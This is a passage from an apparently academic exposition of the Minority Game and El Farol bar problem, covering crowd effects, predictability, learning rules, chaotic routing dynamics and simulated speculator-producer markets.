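Challet and Zhang's first simulations showed only part of this. They gave 1,001 agents histories of 6, 8 and 10 rounds, saw smaller swings each time, and concluded that agents with "larger brains" cope with each other better. In most of their experiments, each agent held five tables. According to Yeung and Zhang, each extra table raises the critical value of α by about one half, so it is near 1.84 for five tables. With 1,001 agents, that means an m of about 11, just beyond the longest history Challet and Zhang tried. When they gave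 agents more tables, raising S from 2 to 9 with m = 5, average winnings generally fell, and agents who switched tables more often tended to win less.

### Crowds and opposing crowds

The two-round pattern in the five-agent example also explains the large swings in the crowded phase. Savit and colleagues describe the pattern for a large population. When a history first appears, agents split roughly as they would by tossing coins. Suppose A wins. When the same history returns, every table that lists A for it has an extra point. An agent with two tables now chooses B only if both list B, which happens one time in four, so about three quarters of the agents choose A and lose. The scores are then level again and the cycle restarts. Among 101 agents, this leaves about 25 winners every second time a history appears.

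The crowd is this large only if points from the other histories leave the tables' scores tied. Longer histories are more numerous, so a table's score includes more points from histories other than the current one. A single extra point then decides fewer agents' choices, and the crowds are smaller.

Hart, Jefferies and colleagues turned this into a calculation in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*. Many of the possible tables are nearly the same, and a reduced set of 2^(m+1) tables gives almost the same volatility as the full set. The reduced set consists of 2^m pairs of opposites, which disagree after every history. Tables from different pairs agree after exactly half of the histories. Agents using the same table form a crowd, and those using its opposite form an *anticrowd*, which always chooses the other side.

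If n agents use one table of a pair and n′ use its opposite, most of their choices cancel out, and together they shift D by n − n′ in one direction or the other. Different pairs are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ² = sum over all pairs of (n − n′)².

Hart and colleagues count the agents on one side, which adds a factor of one quarter. If every agent used a different table and no two tables were opposites, the sum would have N terms equal to 1, and σ² would be N, as with coin tossing. A crowd of 20 with no anticrowd contributes 400, twenty times as much as 20 separate agents, but it contributes nothing if it faces an anticrowd of 20.

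How many agents use a table depends on its rank by score, because each agent uses the better of her two. In the crowded phase the highest-scoring table is the most popular. Its opposite has been wrong whenever it was right, so the opposite has the lowest score and hardly any users. For 101 agents and m = 2, their formula gives these numbers:

| Pair | Agents using the better table | Agents using its opposite | Contribution to σ² |
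|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest scores | 23.7 | 1.6 | 488 |
| Second and seventh | 20.5 | 4.7 | 249 |
| Third and sixth | 17.4 | 7.9 | 90 |
| Fourth and fifth | 14.2 | 11.0 | 10 |

The total is 837, which gives an upper estimate of 8.3 for the volatility. The total would be half as large if a table's popularity were independent of its opposite's, and most simulated games fall between the two figures. Volatility in the crowded phase therefore lies roughly between 1/(6α) and 1/(3α).

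Near m = 5 or 6 the picture changes. In simulations, the opposite of the most popular table is now often popular too. Crowds and anticrowds are of similar size and largely cancel, so the swings fall below those of coin tossing. With much longer histories there are far more tables than agents. Most tables in use have one user, and the opposite usually has none, so few choices cancel. Volatility is then about 1 − 1/(2α). For 101 agents with two tables each, the two approximations give:

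| History length m | α | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 4 to 8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1 to 2 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Coin tossing | – | 1 |

Neither formula works around the minimum, so Hart and colleagues used simulations there to find how popular each table's opposite is. Their theory shows where the swings come from over the whole curve and closely matches simulated volatility, but it does not explain why popular tables come to have popular opposites at intermediate m.

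The herding so far comes from common response. Cajueiro and De Camargo added copying in *Minority game with local interactions due to the presence of herding behavior*. They placed 101 agents on a network, and each agent followed a neighbour's best table if it had a higher score than the agent's own. Volatility was much higher than in the standard game. Copying changed the results most for long histories, where agents had a huge variety of tables available but concentrated on a few. On some networks, volatility no longer had a minimum and just fell as m increased.

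Challet and Zhang had similarly found that, in an evolving population, selecting the most successful agents helped only when something kept adding variety. From time to time they replaced the worst-performing agent with a copy of the best one and set the copy's scores to zero. The swings shrank over time and then levelled off if one of the copied tables could be replaced with a new random one. With exact copies, every agent ended up holding the same tables, and the waste was enormous.

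### Predictability

Volatility measures how many winning places go unfilled, but not whether an agent could use the public history to predict the next winning side. Suppose side B wins 70 percent of the time after the history AAB. An agent whose table prescribes B after AAB could profit from this pattern, which would weaken as more agents did the same.

The usual measure of such patterns is the *predictability* H. Let ⟨D|μ⟩ be the average of D over all rounds that follow the history μ, and let P = 2^m be the number of histories. Then

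H = (1/P) × sum over all histories μ of ⟨D|μ⟩².

If D averages +3, −3, +1 and −1 after the four histories, H is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. H is zero only when D averages zero after every history, so that agents can't use the history to work out which side to choose.

Savit and colleagues looked for these patterns before anyone had defined H. In games with 101 agents and m = 4, they found that each side won half the time after every one of the sixteen possible sequences of four winners. At m = 6, the two sides no longer won equally often after each history. Some agents also won significantly more than half of their rounds when m was 6 or more, but none did when m was lower. Later work showed that H is zero throughout the crowded phase and starts to rise at α = 0.3374, where volatility is lowest.

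In the crowded phase, then, the agents have removed every pattern that their tables can detect, and yet over most of that phase they waste more than coin tossers would. The two facts are compatible because σ² has two parts:

σ² = H + the average variance of D after a given history.

Suppose that after some history D is +51 half the time and −51 the other half. Its average is zero, so this history adds nothing to H. But D² is 2,601 every time, compared with an average of 101 for agents who choose by coin toss. The history alone does not help predict which side will win, and three quarters of the agents lose every round.

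Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, proved that learning minimizes H, not σ². They studied a large population with two tables per agent, random histories, and scores that change in proportion to D. If one of an agent's tables predicts the usually winning side more often than the other, its score rises relative to the other's and she uses it more. This puts her on that side more often, which weakens the pattern. Together, these adjustments steadily lower H to its minimum, which is zero for α up to 0.3374. Nothing in the learning rule reduces the other part of σ². The resulting state is not an equilibrium, because the agents ignore their own effect on D when they score their tables.

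Suppose each agent is more likely, but not certain, to use her better table, and that this probability depends on the difference in score. Yeung and Zhang report that in the crowded phase, making the probability respond more slowly reduces the swings but leaves H unchanged. Two populations can therefore be equally unpredictable and waste very different amounts, so the absence of a pattern doesn't show how well the agents are coordinating. In a simulation with 101 agents and m = 5, just inside the crowded phase, Savit and colleagues found no usable pattern in the histories even though the swings were smaller than under coin tossing.

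Some predictability may help agents to spread out. Above the critical value, some agents become *frozen*, which means they use only one table. Challet and Marsili explain in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* that a frozen agent has a table that remains the better one even while she is using it. Neither table could remain the better one without a lasting pattern. Frozen agents earn more on average than the others. The formulas of the exact solution imply that, at the transition, about two thirds of agents are frozen and volatility in a very large population is about 0.11, so D typically strays from zero a third as far as under coin tossing. In the crowded phase, no agents are frozen. Each agent keeps switching because both of her tables look better when she is not using them.

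The formulas also show why the transition comes where it does. To remove all patterns, the population must meet P conditions, one for each history, and only agents who are still switching can adjust to meet them. At the transition, the number of these agents equals the number of histories. With fewer histories per agent, the population can meet all the conditions in more than one way, and its starting scores determine which one it reaches. Yeung and Zhang note that the swings in this phase are smaller if each agent begins with a strong preference for one of her tables. Lasting differences between agents thus spread them out, even when those differences have nothing to do with the past.

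H measures only patterns that a table of length m can detect. In the m = 4 games, Savit and colleagues found that sequences of five winning sides did help to predict the next one. Challet and Marsili found that in the crowded phase, the side that won after a given history usually loses the next time that history appears, as happened after AA in the five-agent example, so an outsider who remembered the previous result could bet on the other side. They therefore consider the game free of exploitable patterns only at the critical value. Challet and Zhang's agents seem to have profited from such remaining patterns. In a population that mixed agents with histories of 1 to 10 rounds, those with longer histories won more often, although the advantage levelled off at about six rounds.

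### Replacing the history with random numbers

In the explanations above, the history matters because it lets agents spot patterns in past results. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna tested whether the history needs to contain any past results. In every round, Cavagna drew a random sequence of m letters and showed it to all the agents instead of the real history. The agents looked up their answers to this fake history, and a table still earned a point when its answer matched the side that really won.

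With 101 agents, the volatility curve was the same as before, with the same minimum at the same m. It also changed in the same way when agents held more tables, and the swings grew with N at the same rates in each phase. But when Cavagna gave each agent a different fake history, the agents did no better or worse than coin tossers, whatever m and S were. The curve therefore depended on all agents receiving the same information, whether or not it was true. In *Physics and Complexity*, Sherrington (2012) describes the history as a carrier of the interaction between agents. It links their choices as a shared signal would link those of the swimmers at the pool.

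Even a random number can help predict the winning side. Yeung and Zhang report that, above the critical value, the winning side still depends on the fake history. The number is unrelated to past results, but the agents use it to look up their choices in their tables, so an observer could learn that A usually wins when, say, the sequence BAB appears.

Cavagna concluded that the agents' memory is irrelevant and that the game leaves no room for forecasts based on understanding the past. Two later corrections narrowed this claim, one for each phase. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (Challet and Marsili, 2000) compared real and random histories with m = 8. The results agreed in the crowded phase, but above the critical value of α, real histories gave lower volatility and lower predictability. When one side tends to win after certain histories, some histories occur more often than others.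 If A usually wins after AAA, the next history is usually AAA again. The agents meet fewer different histories in practice, so the effective value of α is smaller and closer to the optimum. Random histories all occur equally often, so they don't produce this effect.

In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated the crowded phase with up to 3,232 agents and averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each setting. When α was below about 0.2, real histories produced higher volatility than random ones, and the gap widened as the population grew. Cavagna had used 101 agents, too few to show the effect because it was smaller than the differences between runs.

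Their explanation is that real histories keep resetting the scores. Deep in the crowded phase, the sequence of winners tends to pass through every history twice in each stretch of 2^(m+1) rounds, with A winning one time and B the other. All tables then have equal scores again, and the agents are ready to form the same crowds. Random histories don't follow this pattern, so differences between scores can build up, and agents stick with one table for longer and coordinate slightly better. In *Effective memory of the minority game*, Hung and Liaw also report substantial differences between real and random histories in this phase.

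Cavagna's main finding survives these corrections. The two phases, the volatility minimum between them and the need for shared information do not depend on whether the history is real, although the exact level of volatility does. The corrections also qualify the rule that volatility depends only on α, because with real histories and α below about 0.1 it also depends on the number of agents.

### El Farol as a minority game

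The minority game drops the bar's attendance figures and its 60 percent limit. In their paper on El Farol, Challet and colleagues showed that under certain conditions this does not change the mathematics. They modified Arthur's model in three steps and then compared the result with the minority game.

They first score a predictor by whether it gives the right decision, not by how close its forecast is. Next, they record only whether each past attendance was above or below the bar's limit L. An agent who looks back m weeks then sees one of 2^m histories, and her predictor becomes a table that assigns "go" or "stay" to each. Finally, they fill in the tables at random, with a proportion g of the entries set to "go". They call predictors consistent, or unbiased, when g equals L/N, which is 60 percent for El Farol.

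Attendance minus the limit can now be written as a sum over the agents:

attendance − L = sum over agents of (a − L/N),

where a is 1 for an agent who goes and 0 for one who stays. If the tables are consistent, each term in the sum is zero on average when an answer is drawn at random. The same is true of the +1s and −1s that make up D in the minority game. The terms have a different typical size, since the variance of one answer is 0.24 at a limit of 60 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent. They are also slightly lopsided, but this has no effect in a large population.

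The learning rule carries over too. Scores rise or fall in proportion to the gap between attendance and the limit, and the agents end up using their tables in the proportions that minimise

H = average over all histories of (mean attendance after that history − L)².

Challet and colleagues solved this for a large population with random histories and two tables per agent, and obtained the minority game's equations whenever g = L/N. The bar therefore has the same two phases and the same critical value, 0.3374. For 100 people, this value corresponds to about 34 histories, or looking back five weeks. People who look back only two or three weeks form crowds, and those who look back ten weeks behave almost as if they were deciding at random, going with probability 0.6.

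In one simulation, the bar had 60 seats, and each person decided whether to go by looking up the past two weeks' attendance in tables where half the entries were "go". With about 120 people, half of whom would fill the bar, attendance averaged about 60. But it deviated from 60 by more than it would have if each person had gone independently with probability one half.

The equivalence depends on how often the tables contain "go". If they contain it slightly too often or too seldom, the crowded phase covers a smaller range of α, and with enough bias it disappears. For a 60 percent limit and four-week histories, their formula gives a bias of about seven percentage points for this to happen. The bias gives people a lasting reason to prefer whichever of their tables corrects the error, so attendance swings less, but average attendance no longer equals the limit.

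Arthur's bar model does not meet these conditions, because its agents use exact attendance figures and score predictors by the size of their errors. But Zambrano's run of his code shows large swings and alternates between crowded and uncrowded weeks, which resembles the crowded phase.

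## Which learners reach an equilibrium

The bar problem and the minority game both have equilibria, but in most of the models discussed so far the agents never settle on one. This is partly because of how they learn. They may react so strongly to the last result that they overshoot, and they ignore that their own choice adds to the crowd.

### A minority game without histories

De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, strip the minority game of its histories and tables. Each agent has only a score y, which measures how strongly she leans towards side A. She chooses A with probability

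e^y / (e^y + e^(−y)),

so a score of 0 means a fair coin and a score of 1 means choosing A 88 percent of the time. After each round she lowers her score if A was crowded and raises it if B was. The change is g times D/N, where D is again the number of agents on A minus the number on B, and g is the learning rate.

If all agents start with the same score, their scores stay equal, because they all react to the same D. In a large population D/N is close to its average, tanh(y), a function that rises from −1 to 1 and nearly equals y when y is small. One equation then describes everybody:

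new y = y − g tanh(y).

A score of 0 stays at 0. Each agent then chooses either side with equal probability, which is the symmetric mixed equilibrium. If a small disturbance moves the score to y, tanh(y) is about y, so the next score is about (1 − g)y. The disturbance dies out only if 1 − g lies between −1 and 1, so g must be below 2. The table shows the percentage of agents on side A in a population that starts with a score of 0.5.

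| Learning rate g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 63 | 57 | 53 | 52 | 51 |
| 1.8 | 73 | 34 | 62 | 41 | 57 | 44 |
| 2.5 | 73 | 21 | 83 | 15 | 85 | 15 |

At a rate of 0.5, the agents gradually return to balance, and at 1.8 they overshoot by less each time. At 2.5, the swings grow until each update exactly reverses the score. From then on, the agents herd by common response, with just over 85 percent choosing A in one round and B in the next. The share of wasted places does not shrink as the population grows.

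Agents who start with different scores can learn faster without this happening. De Martino and Marsili show that the limit on g is 2 divided by the volatility at the balanced state. If half the agents start with a score of 1 and half with −1, that volatility is 0.42 and the limit rises to about 4.8. One half of the population then mostly chooses A and the other half mostly chooses B, so a change in score common to all agents causes fewer of them to switch.

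Identical agents that learn slowly only match the coin-tossing benchmark, a volatility of 1. They never reach the game's other equilibria, in which the two sides are as close in size as possible in every round.

### The agent's own effect

Suppose 100 agents split evenly between A and B, so that D is 0 and no agent's score changes. An agent that chose A faced 49 others on A and 50 on B, so it was right to choose the emptier side. The same is true of every agent that chose B. If the agents reacted to the others' choices instead of to the total, each would become slightly more likely to repeat its own choice.

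De Martino and Marsili add this correction by subtracting η times the agent's own choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) from D before she updates her score. With η = 0 she ignores her own effect on D, and with η = 1 she removes it completely. In their analysis of η = 1, each agent eventually settles on one option and keeps choosing it. D is then 0, or ±1 if the number of agents is odd, and nobody gains by switching. They report that the agents also reach an equilibrium for any η between 0 and 1.

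In the full minority game, the own effect makes the table an agent is using look worse than it is. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina worked out the consequences for a very large population. They assumed that each agent draws her tables at random, histories are random, and a table gains or loses points in proportion to D. The probability that an agent uses a table rises exponentially with its score.

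When she uses a table, her own choice makes her side one larger, so the table earns one point less than it would have if she had only watched. Her other table prescribes the same side after about half of the histories, so on average her choice doesn't change its score. She therefore overrates the table she is not using by about one point a round. When she switches to it, it earns less than she expected, and she starts to overrate the table she left. Marsili and colleagues compare this to Murphy's law.

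In the long run, the own effect of one point matters about as much to a table's score as D, the difference between the sides, however large the population. D is larger in a typical round, averaging about 8 in size for 101 coin tossers, but it is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so its contributions largely cancel over many rounds. The own effect always has the same sign, so it adds up.

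### Minimising predictability or volatility

Agents who ignore their own effect on D minimise the predictability H. Marsili and colleagues compare them with agents who know what each table would have earned, allowing for how its use would have changed D. These agents instead minimise the volatility σ². Each ends up using a single table, and together they reach an equilibrium. The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the population, and the starting scores determine which one the agents reach.

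In these equilibria nobody switches tables, so a given history always produces the same D, and almost all of the remaining volatility is predictable. Such patterns can persist in equilibrium because exploiting one partly removes it. A newcomer who joined the minority side would earn |D| − 1, which is zero if the sides differ by only one agent.

For agents with two tables each, the volatility in equilibrium is at least

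(1 − 0.56/√α)²

when α, the number of histories per agent, is above about 0.32. Below that, the bound is zero. Simulated equilibria lie close to it. With 101 agents and histories of eight rounds, the formula gives about 0.42, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary minority-game agents in the exact solution and 1 for coin tossers. (The rougher crowd-anticrowd approximation puts the ordinary game higher, at 0.80.) Giving agents more tables improves these equilibria, whereas in the ordinary game it eventually makes the outcome worse.

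Agents in the original game could not make the full calculation, because they learn only which side won and not by how much. Marsili and colleagues found that a cruder correction is enough, in which each agent adds a fixed bonus η to the score of the table she has just used. Apart from a constant, the agents then minimise

(1 − η)H + ησ²,

where σ² includes the variation from each agent's separate random choices but not any synchronised swings.

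This formula explains why a tiny bonus can have a large effect. In the crowded phase with no bonus, a wide range of population states minimise the quantity equally well. H is zero in all of them, but σ² differs, and nothing pulls the agents towards the states with lower σ². Even a slight bonus makes the quantity differ between these states, and the agents move all the way to states where each of them uses one table. A smaller bonus presumably takes longer to work, but the agents end up in about the same state. Above the critical value of α, the quantity has a single minimum, which shifts only gradually as the bonus grows.

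In simulations, too, volatility dropped abruptly as soon as η rose above zero when α was about 0.08, but declined smoothly when α was about 0.63. The abrupt drop could be several orders of magnitude where the agents had been forming large synchronised crowds. The exact solution covers only the case without a bonus, so the estimated size of the drop comes from an approximation and these simulations.

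The correction is consistent with self-interest. Marsili and colleagues show that if the others' behaviour stays the same, an agent's average payoff never falls as her own η rises towards 1. Above 1, she overvalues the table she is using and may stick with it even if it is the worse one.

### Regulars and people who stay at home

An agent who learns only from the payoffs she has received doesn't need this correction, because those payoffs already include her own effect on the crowd. In *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, Whitehead (2008) applied one such rule, *reinforcement learning*, in which agents become more likely to repeat a choice the higher its payoffs have been. He treated the bar as a market entry game, in which agents choose whether to enter and entering is worth less the more others do. He found that a single population of reinforcement learners eventually splits into agents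 who always go and agents who almost never do.

Small differences can grow because each person's habit affects everyone else's experience. Someone who happens to go on several quiet nights becomes more likely to return. Her presence makes the bar slightly worse for the others, who become less likely to go. If everybody starts out alike, who becomes a regular depends only on early luck.

This kind of sorting can be efficient and still seem unfair. If 60 of the pool's members always swim and 40 never do, the swimmers get 1 unit a week each and the others get nothing. But in the symmetric mixed equilibrium all 100 members average 0, so sorting makes 60 members better off and none worse off. The 40 have a stronger complaint if the alternative is taking turns, which would give every member 0.6 a week.

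In the minority game, the result can look more or less unfair depending on how losses are scored. When 101 agents settle permanently on two sides, 50 win every round and 51 never win, whereas if all 101 toss coins, each wins about 46 percent of the time. But if an agent in the majority loses |D| points, as in the exact solution, each permanent loser loses 1 point a round, which is also the average coin tosser's net loss. Coin tossers lose less often, but they are sometimes in a much larger majority and then lose more points.

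Learners do not always sort themselves into groups, and when they do, every group may still be able to win. Yeung and Zhang describe an *evolutionary minority game* in which each agent has a probability of choosing whichever side won the last time the current history appeared, and changes that probability slightly when its score falls too low. If a win adds as much to the score as a loss subtracts, most agents end up almost always choosing that earlier winner or almost always choosing the opposite side. Neither group is tied to one side, so both can win from time to time. When a win added only 97 percent of what a loss subtracted, the agents clustered around a probability of one half.

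### Cycles and chaos on two roads

Computer scientists usually call crowding games congestion games and describe them by what each agent wants to minimize, such as the delay on a road. If the agents move one at a time, and only when they gain, they must eventually reach an equilibrium. This is because a single quantity, called the *potential*, falls with each move by exactly the amount the mover gains, and it cannot fall forever. The guarantee no longer holds when several agents move at once. For example, two agents sharing a server may both switch to an empty one, find themselves sharing again, and both switch back.

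The *multiplicative weights update* is a standard learning rule for these games. An agent keeps a probability for each resource. After every round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for resources with higher costs, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the two common versions, this factor is 1 − εC (linear) or (1 − ε)^C (exponential), where ε is the learning rate and C is the resource's cost. The two versions are almost the same when ε is small, and textbooks often treat them as interchangeable.

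*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the linear and exponential versions of multiplicative weights can behave very differently when the learning rate ε is large. The linear version converges to an equilibrium in every congestion game, for any number of agents, even if their fixed learning rates differ. The theorem requires that the update multiplies weights only by positive factors, that every agent starts with some chance of using each of her options, and that the points where learning stops are isolated. Each agent must also know the expected cost of every option, given the probabilities the others are using. Under these conditions, the expected potential falls every round until learning stops.

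The exponential version can fail with only two agents and two identical servers. Suppose an agent's loss is one half when it uses a server alone and 1 when both agents use the same one. The agents start with the same probabilities and learn so fast that a loss of 1 divides an option's weight by about 22,000. From almost every such starting point, they end up alternating between the servers together. If y is the score for an agent's probability, as in the first model of this section, each update changes y to exactly y − 2.5 tanh(y). The bottom row of the table therefore describes both these two agents and a large crowd.

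With the linear version, the same two agents settle at a probability of one half. This is an equilibrium, but they still collide half the time. Because they start alike and follow the same deterministic rule, their probabilities stay equal, so they can never settle on separate servers.

Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the exponential version is *chaotic* in the sense of Li and Yorke when one server is 40 percent slower than the other and the learning rate is raised further. It then has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then separate again. The definition does not imply that a typical starting point leads to irregular behaviour.

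For large populations the learning rate need not be extreme. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, modelled a continuous mass of drivers choosing between two roads, with delays proportional to the number of cars. All drivers know both delays from the previous day and use the exponential version with one fixed rate. What matters is the product

a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)),

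where N is the total traffic, in units that make the two roads' delay coefficients add up to 1. If a share b of the drivers uses the first road in equilibrium, this equilibrium is stable only up to

a = 2/(b(1 − b)).

For two identical roads, the limit is a = 8. The update to the score y is then y − (a/4) tanh(y), so this is the earlier limit of 2 in different units. Above this limit, drivers end up switching roads together from almost every starting point. If the roads differ, the limit is higher, but enough traffic always produces Li–Yorke chaos. With b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable at about a = 9.5. As traffic grows further, the drivers' choices go through cycles of two and four days before becoming chaotic.

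Drivers react to the delay itself, and the gap between the two roads' delays grows with the number of cars. Enough traffic therefore makes the equilibrium unstable, however small the learning rate ε is.

Chotibut and colleagues also proved that the long-run average share of drivers on each road equals the equilibrium share, even in the chaotic cases. The average delays on the two roads are equal too. These averages match an equilibrium, but the drivers' total delay exceeds the optimum by an amount proportional to the variance of the flow. On two identical roads with a = 10, it is about 50 percent above the optimum, and with very heavy traffic it approaches twice the optimum. If the drivers instead chose independently with probability one half, a large population would split almost evenly and its total delay would be close to the optimum.

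The waste can be far greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) studied two identical roads whose delay grows as the p-th power of traffic. Once the equilibrium is unstable, the drivers again alternate between the roads, and as a grows their average delay approaches 2^p times the optimum, or sixteen times for p = 4. They also found chaos with a form of gradient descent, another standard learning method, so the problem is not limited to multiplicative weights.

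Whether real learners would cross these limits depends partly on how they measure delays. The usual convergence guarantees assume that learners divide each delay by the largest possible delay, which keeps each step small. Piliouras and colleagues object that drivers would then need to know the total traffic and the shape of the delay curve, and would barely react to the delays they experience. They argue that people respond to the unscaled delays. A learning rate that shrinks over time also restores stability eventually if traffic stays constant, but Chotibut and colleagues show that chaos can last arbitrarily long first.

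According to Piliouras and colleagues, Bielawski and others showed in 2025 that chaos arises even when groups of drivers start differently and learn at different rates. Giving less weight to old costs may help more. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, cite earlier work in which this prevented chaos under some conditions.

Their own model adds a rare disaster, such as a serious accident, that becomes more likely on a road as more people use it. All drivers share one estimate of this risk and revise it gradually. The shared estimate produces new kinds of cycle and can make the outcome depend on where the drivers start. For some settings, the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances, but drivers who start further away end up in a cycle or in chaos. The long-run averages still match the equilibrium, as in the simpler model.

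### Predicting rational opponents

None of these learners tries to predict what the others will do next, but more rational agents that do try can still fail. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) studied players who forecast each other's behaviour from past actions and always choose the best action given that forecast. Each player knows her own payoffs but not her opponent's. Foster and Young proved that in some games such players cannot learn to predict one another even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. The players' forecast probabilities remain well away from the true ones for a positive fraction of the time.

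The standard example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Before the first round, small random amounts are added to each player's payoffs and then stay fixed. The argument is simplest if both players care only about the current round. A rational player randomises only if her forecast of the other player's choice makes heads and tails worth exactly the same to her, which almost never happens when payoffs have been randomly shifted. She therefore almost always makes a definite choice. For any pair of definite choices, one player would do better by switching. That player chose the best reply to her forecast, so her forecast must have been wrong.

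The argument does not carry over directly to crowding games, because matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomness, while the pool game has a vast number of such equilibria. For example, if the same 60 members swim every week, everyone can forecast everyone else correctly. Whitehead's learners sort themselves in much the same way without forecasting one another.

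## Traders who exploit a price pattern

Traders in a financial market look for patterns in prices and rarely need to predict any one opponent. A pattern becomes less profitable as more traders exploit it.

Suppose that every Monday 58 firms need to buy a currency and 42 need to sell it, whatever the price. The surplus of 16 buyers pushes the price up. Under the minority game's payoffs, each seller gains 16 and each buyer loses 16, so the firms together lose 256. Speculators who notice the pattern start to sell on Mondays, and each reduces the surplus by one.

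| Speculators selling | Surplus of buyers | Gain per speculator | Speculators' total gain | Firms' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | 0 | −256 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | −128 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 48 | −64 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −4 | −4 | −80 | 64 |

The speculators' combined profit would be highest if eight of them traded, but a ninth would still gain 7 by joining. The price pattern disappears when 16 trade and reverses when more do.

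In his 2009 blog post *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a regularity in a market tends to disappear once traders can see it and profit from it. Induction means expecting a past regularity to continue, which is safe for sunrises because, unlike prices, they do not depend on what anyone expects.

### Producers and speculators

*Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, describes a simulated market with many such patterns at once. In each round, all traders see the same news item, drawn at random from P possible ones, and each trader buys or sells one unit. If D is the number of buyers minus the number of sellers, every seller gains D and every buyer loses D. The traders' combined loss is therefore D², which averages σ².

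*Producers* need the market for their ordinary business, such as financing or insuring against price changes. Each has one table that fixes what she does after each news item, and she follows it even when she loses money. Producers therefore always create the same surplus of buyers or sellers after a given item. *Speculators* are ordinary minority-game agents with two tables each. A speculator cannot trade only after a profitable news item, because both her tables prescribe a trade after every item. She gains only if one table opposes the producers' surplus often enough.

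For a market with 100 news items and 1,000 producers, the exact solution gives these averages per round:

| Speculators | Predictability H | Gain per producer | Gain per speculator | Combined loss σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | −1.00 | – | 1,000 |
| 200 | 542 | −0.68 | 0.61 | 553 |
| 400 | 217 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 237 |
| 600 | 36 | −0.15 | 0.14 | 64 |
| 735 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 33 |

The first speculator to enter would gain about 0.77 a round. As more enter, H falls, reaching zero at a critical number of about 735 speculators. The average speculator is then losing slightly, but would lose much more, 1 a round, by tossing a fair coin. If all 735 tossed coins, the combined loss would be 1,735 instead of 33.

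Beyond the critical number, the market enters the crowded phase. H stays at zero and producers break even, but the speculators' losses grow.

Challet and colleagues call the relation between the two groups symbiotic. Speculators profit from the patterns that producers create, and by trading against those patterns they reduce the producers' losses. In the table, 400 speculators together gain about 159 a round, while the producers lose about 600 less than they would without speculators. The groups' interests still differ, because producers do best when speculators have removed every pattern, whereas speculators as a group earn most when there are slightly fewer than 400 of them.

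Speculators also benefit only if there are enough producers. When each speculator's two tables are opposites, speculators can profit on average only if there are more than 1.868 producers per news item. In simulations with 64 producers and 256 news items, speculators lost money regardless of how many speculators there were.

The term "symbiosis" implies that producers benefit from trading, even though they lose money on average in the market and could avoid those losses by staying out. The model assumes that they need the market to conduct more profitable business elsewhere, but it does not include the profits from that business. It can therefore show that speculators reduce producers' trading losses, but not whether producers are right to trade.

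### Speculators who may stay out

Real speculators can stop trading when they lose money. In one version of the model, Challet and colleagues let a speculator trade only when one of her tables had a positive score. The market then stayed close to the critical point. It remained slightly predictable, and producers lost very little. Adding producers drew in more speculators.

In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues argue that real markets should also operate near this point, because unused patterns attract traders until hardly any profit remains. Galla and Zhang (2009), in *Minority games, evolving capitals and replicator dynamics*, found that bankruptcy can have a similar effect. In their model, each speculator has one table and always trades a fixed fraction of their money, and half of the speculators eventually lose everything. However rich the producers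 are, H reaches zero when there are two speculators for every news item, because the surviving half then have just enough separate fortunes to cancel the surplus after each item.

Letting speculators stay out does not always keep the market calm. In *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang gave speculators a small fixed reward ε, like bank interest, for each round in which they did not trade. As the number of potential speculators grew past the critical point, the number trading levelled off at just enough to use up the producers' patterns. Without producers, the number trading fell to zero. Speculators took turns without planning to, trading for a while and then watching until conditions improved.

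Whether the reward for trading is positive or negative matters more than its size. De Martino and Marsili report that if speculators have even a slight incentive to trade, the number trading and the volatility both keep growing after the price patterns have disappeared.

With a very large pool of potential speculators, the market can also crash. One simulation had 9,600 speculators and 320 producers. Just after a crash, almost no speculators traded, so the producers' patterns went unused and the tables that exploited them gained points. Speculators returned gradually, and their numbers swung more and more widely. Eventually a large group entered at once and moved the price so sharply that most of them left again. Because the model treats buying and selling alike, these jumps were as likely to go up as down.

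The rush is herding by common response, because all the speculators had been scoring their tables against the same prices. It also depends on the speculators ignoring their own effect on prices. When they accounted for that effect even roughly, each settled on one table or stayed out of the market for good, and the bursts of large price changes disappeared.

### Why some of the pattern should remain

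If speculators can leave, the size of the remaining pattern depends on how much they need to earn. Grossman and Stiglitz had already made a more general argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected everything anyone could find out, a trader who paid for research would earn no more than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But without research, the information could not get into prices. Prices can therefore be only partly informative, leaving enough profit to repay traders for their research. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

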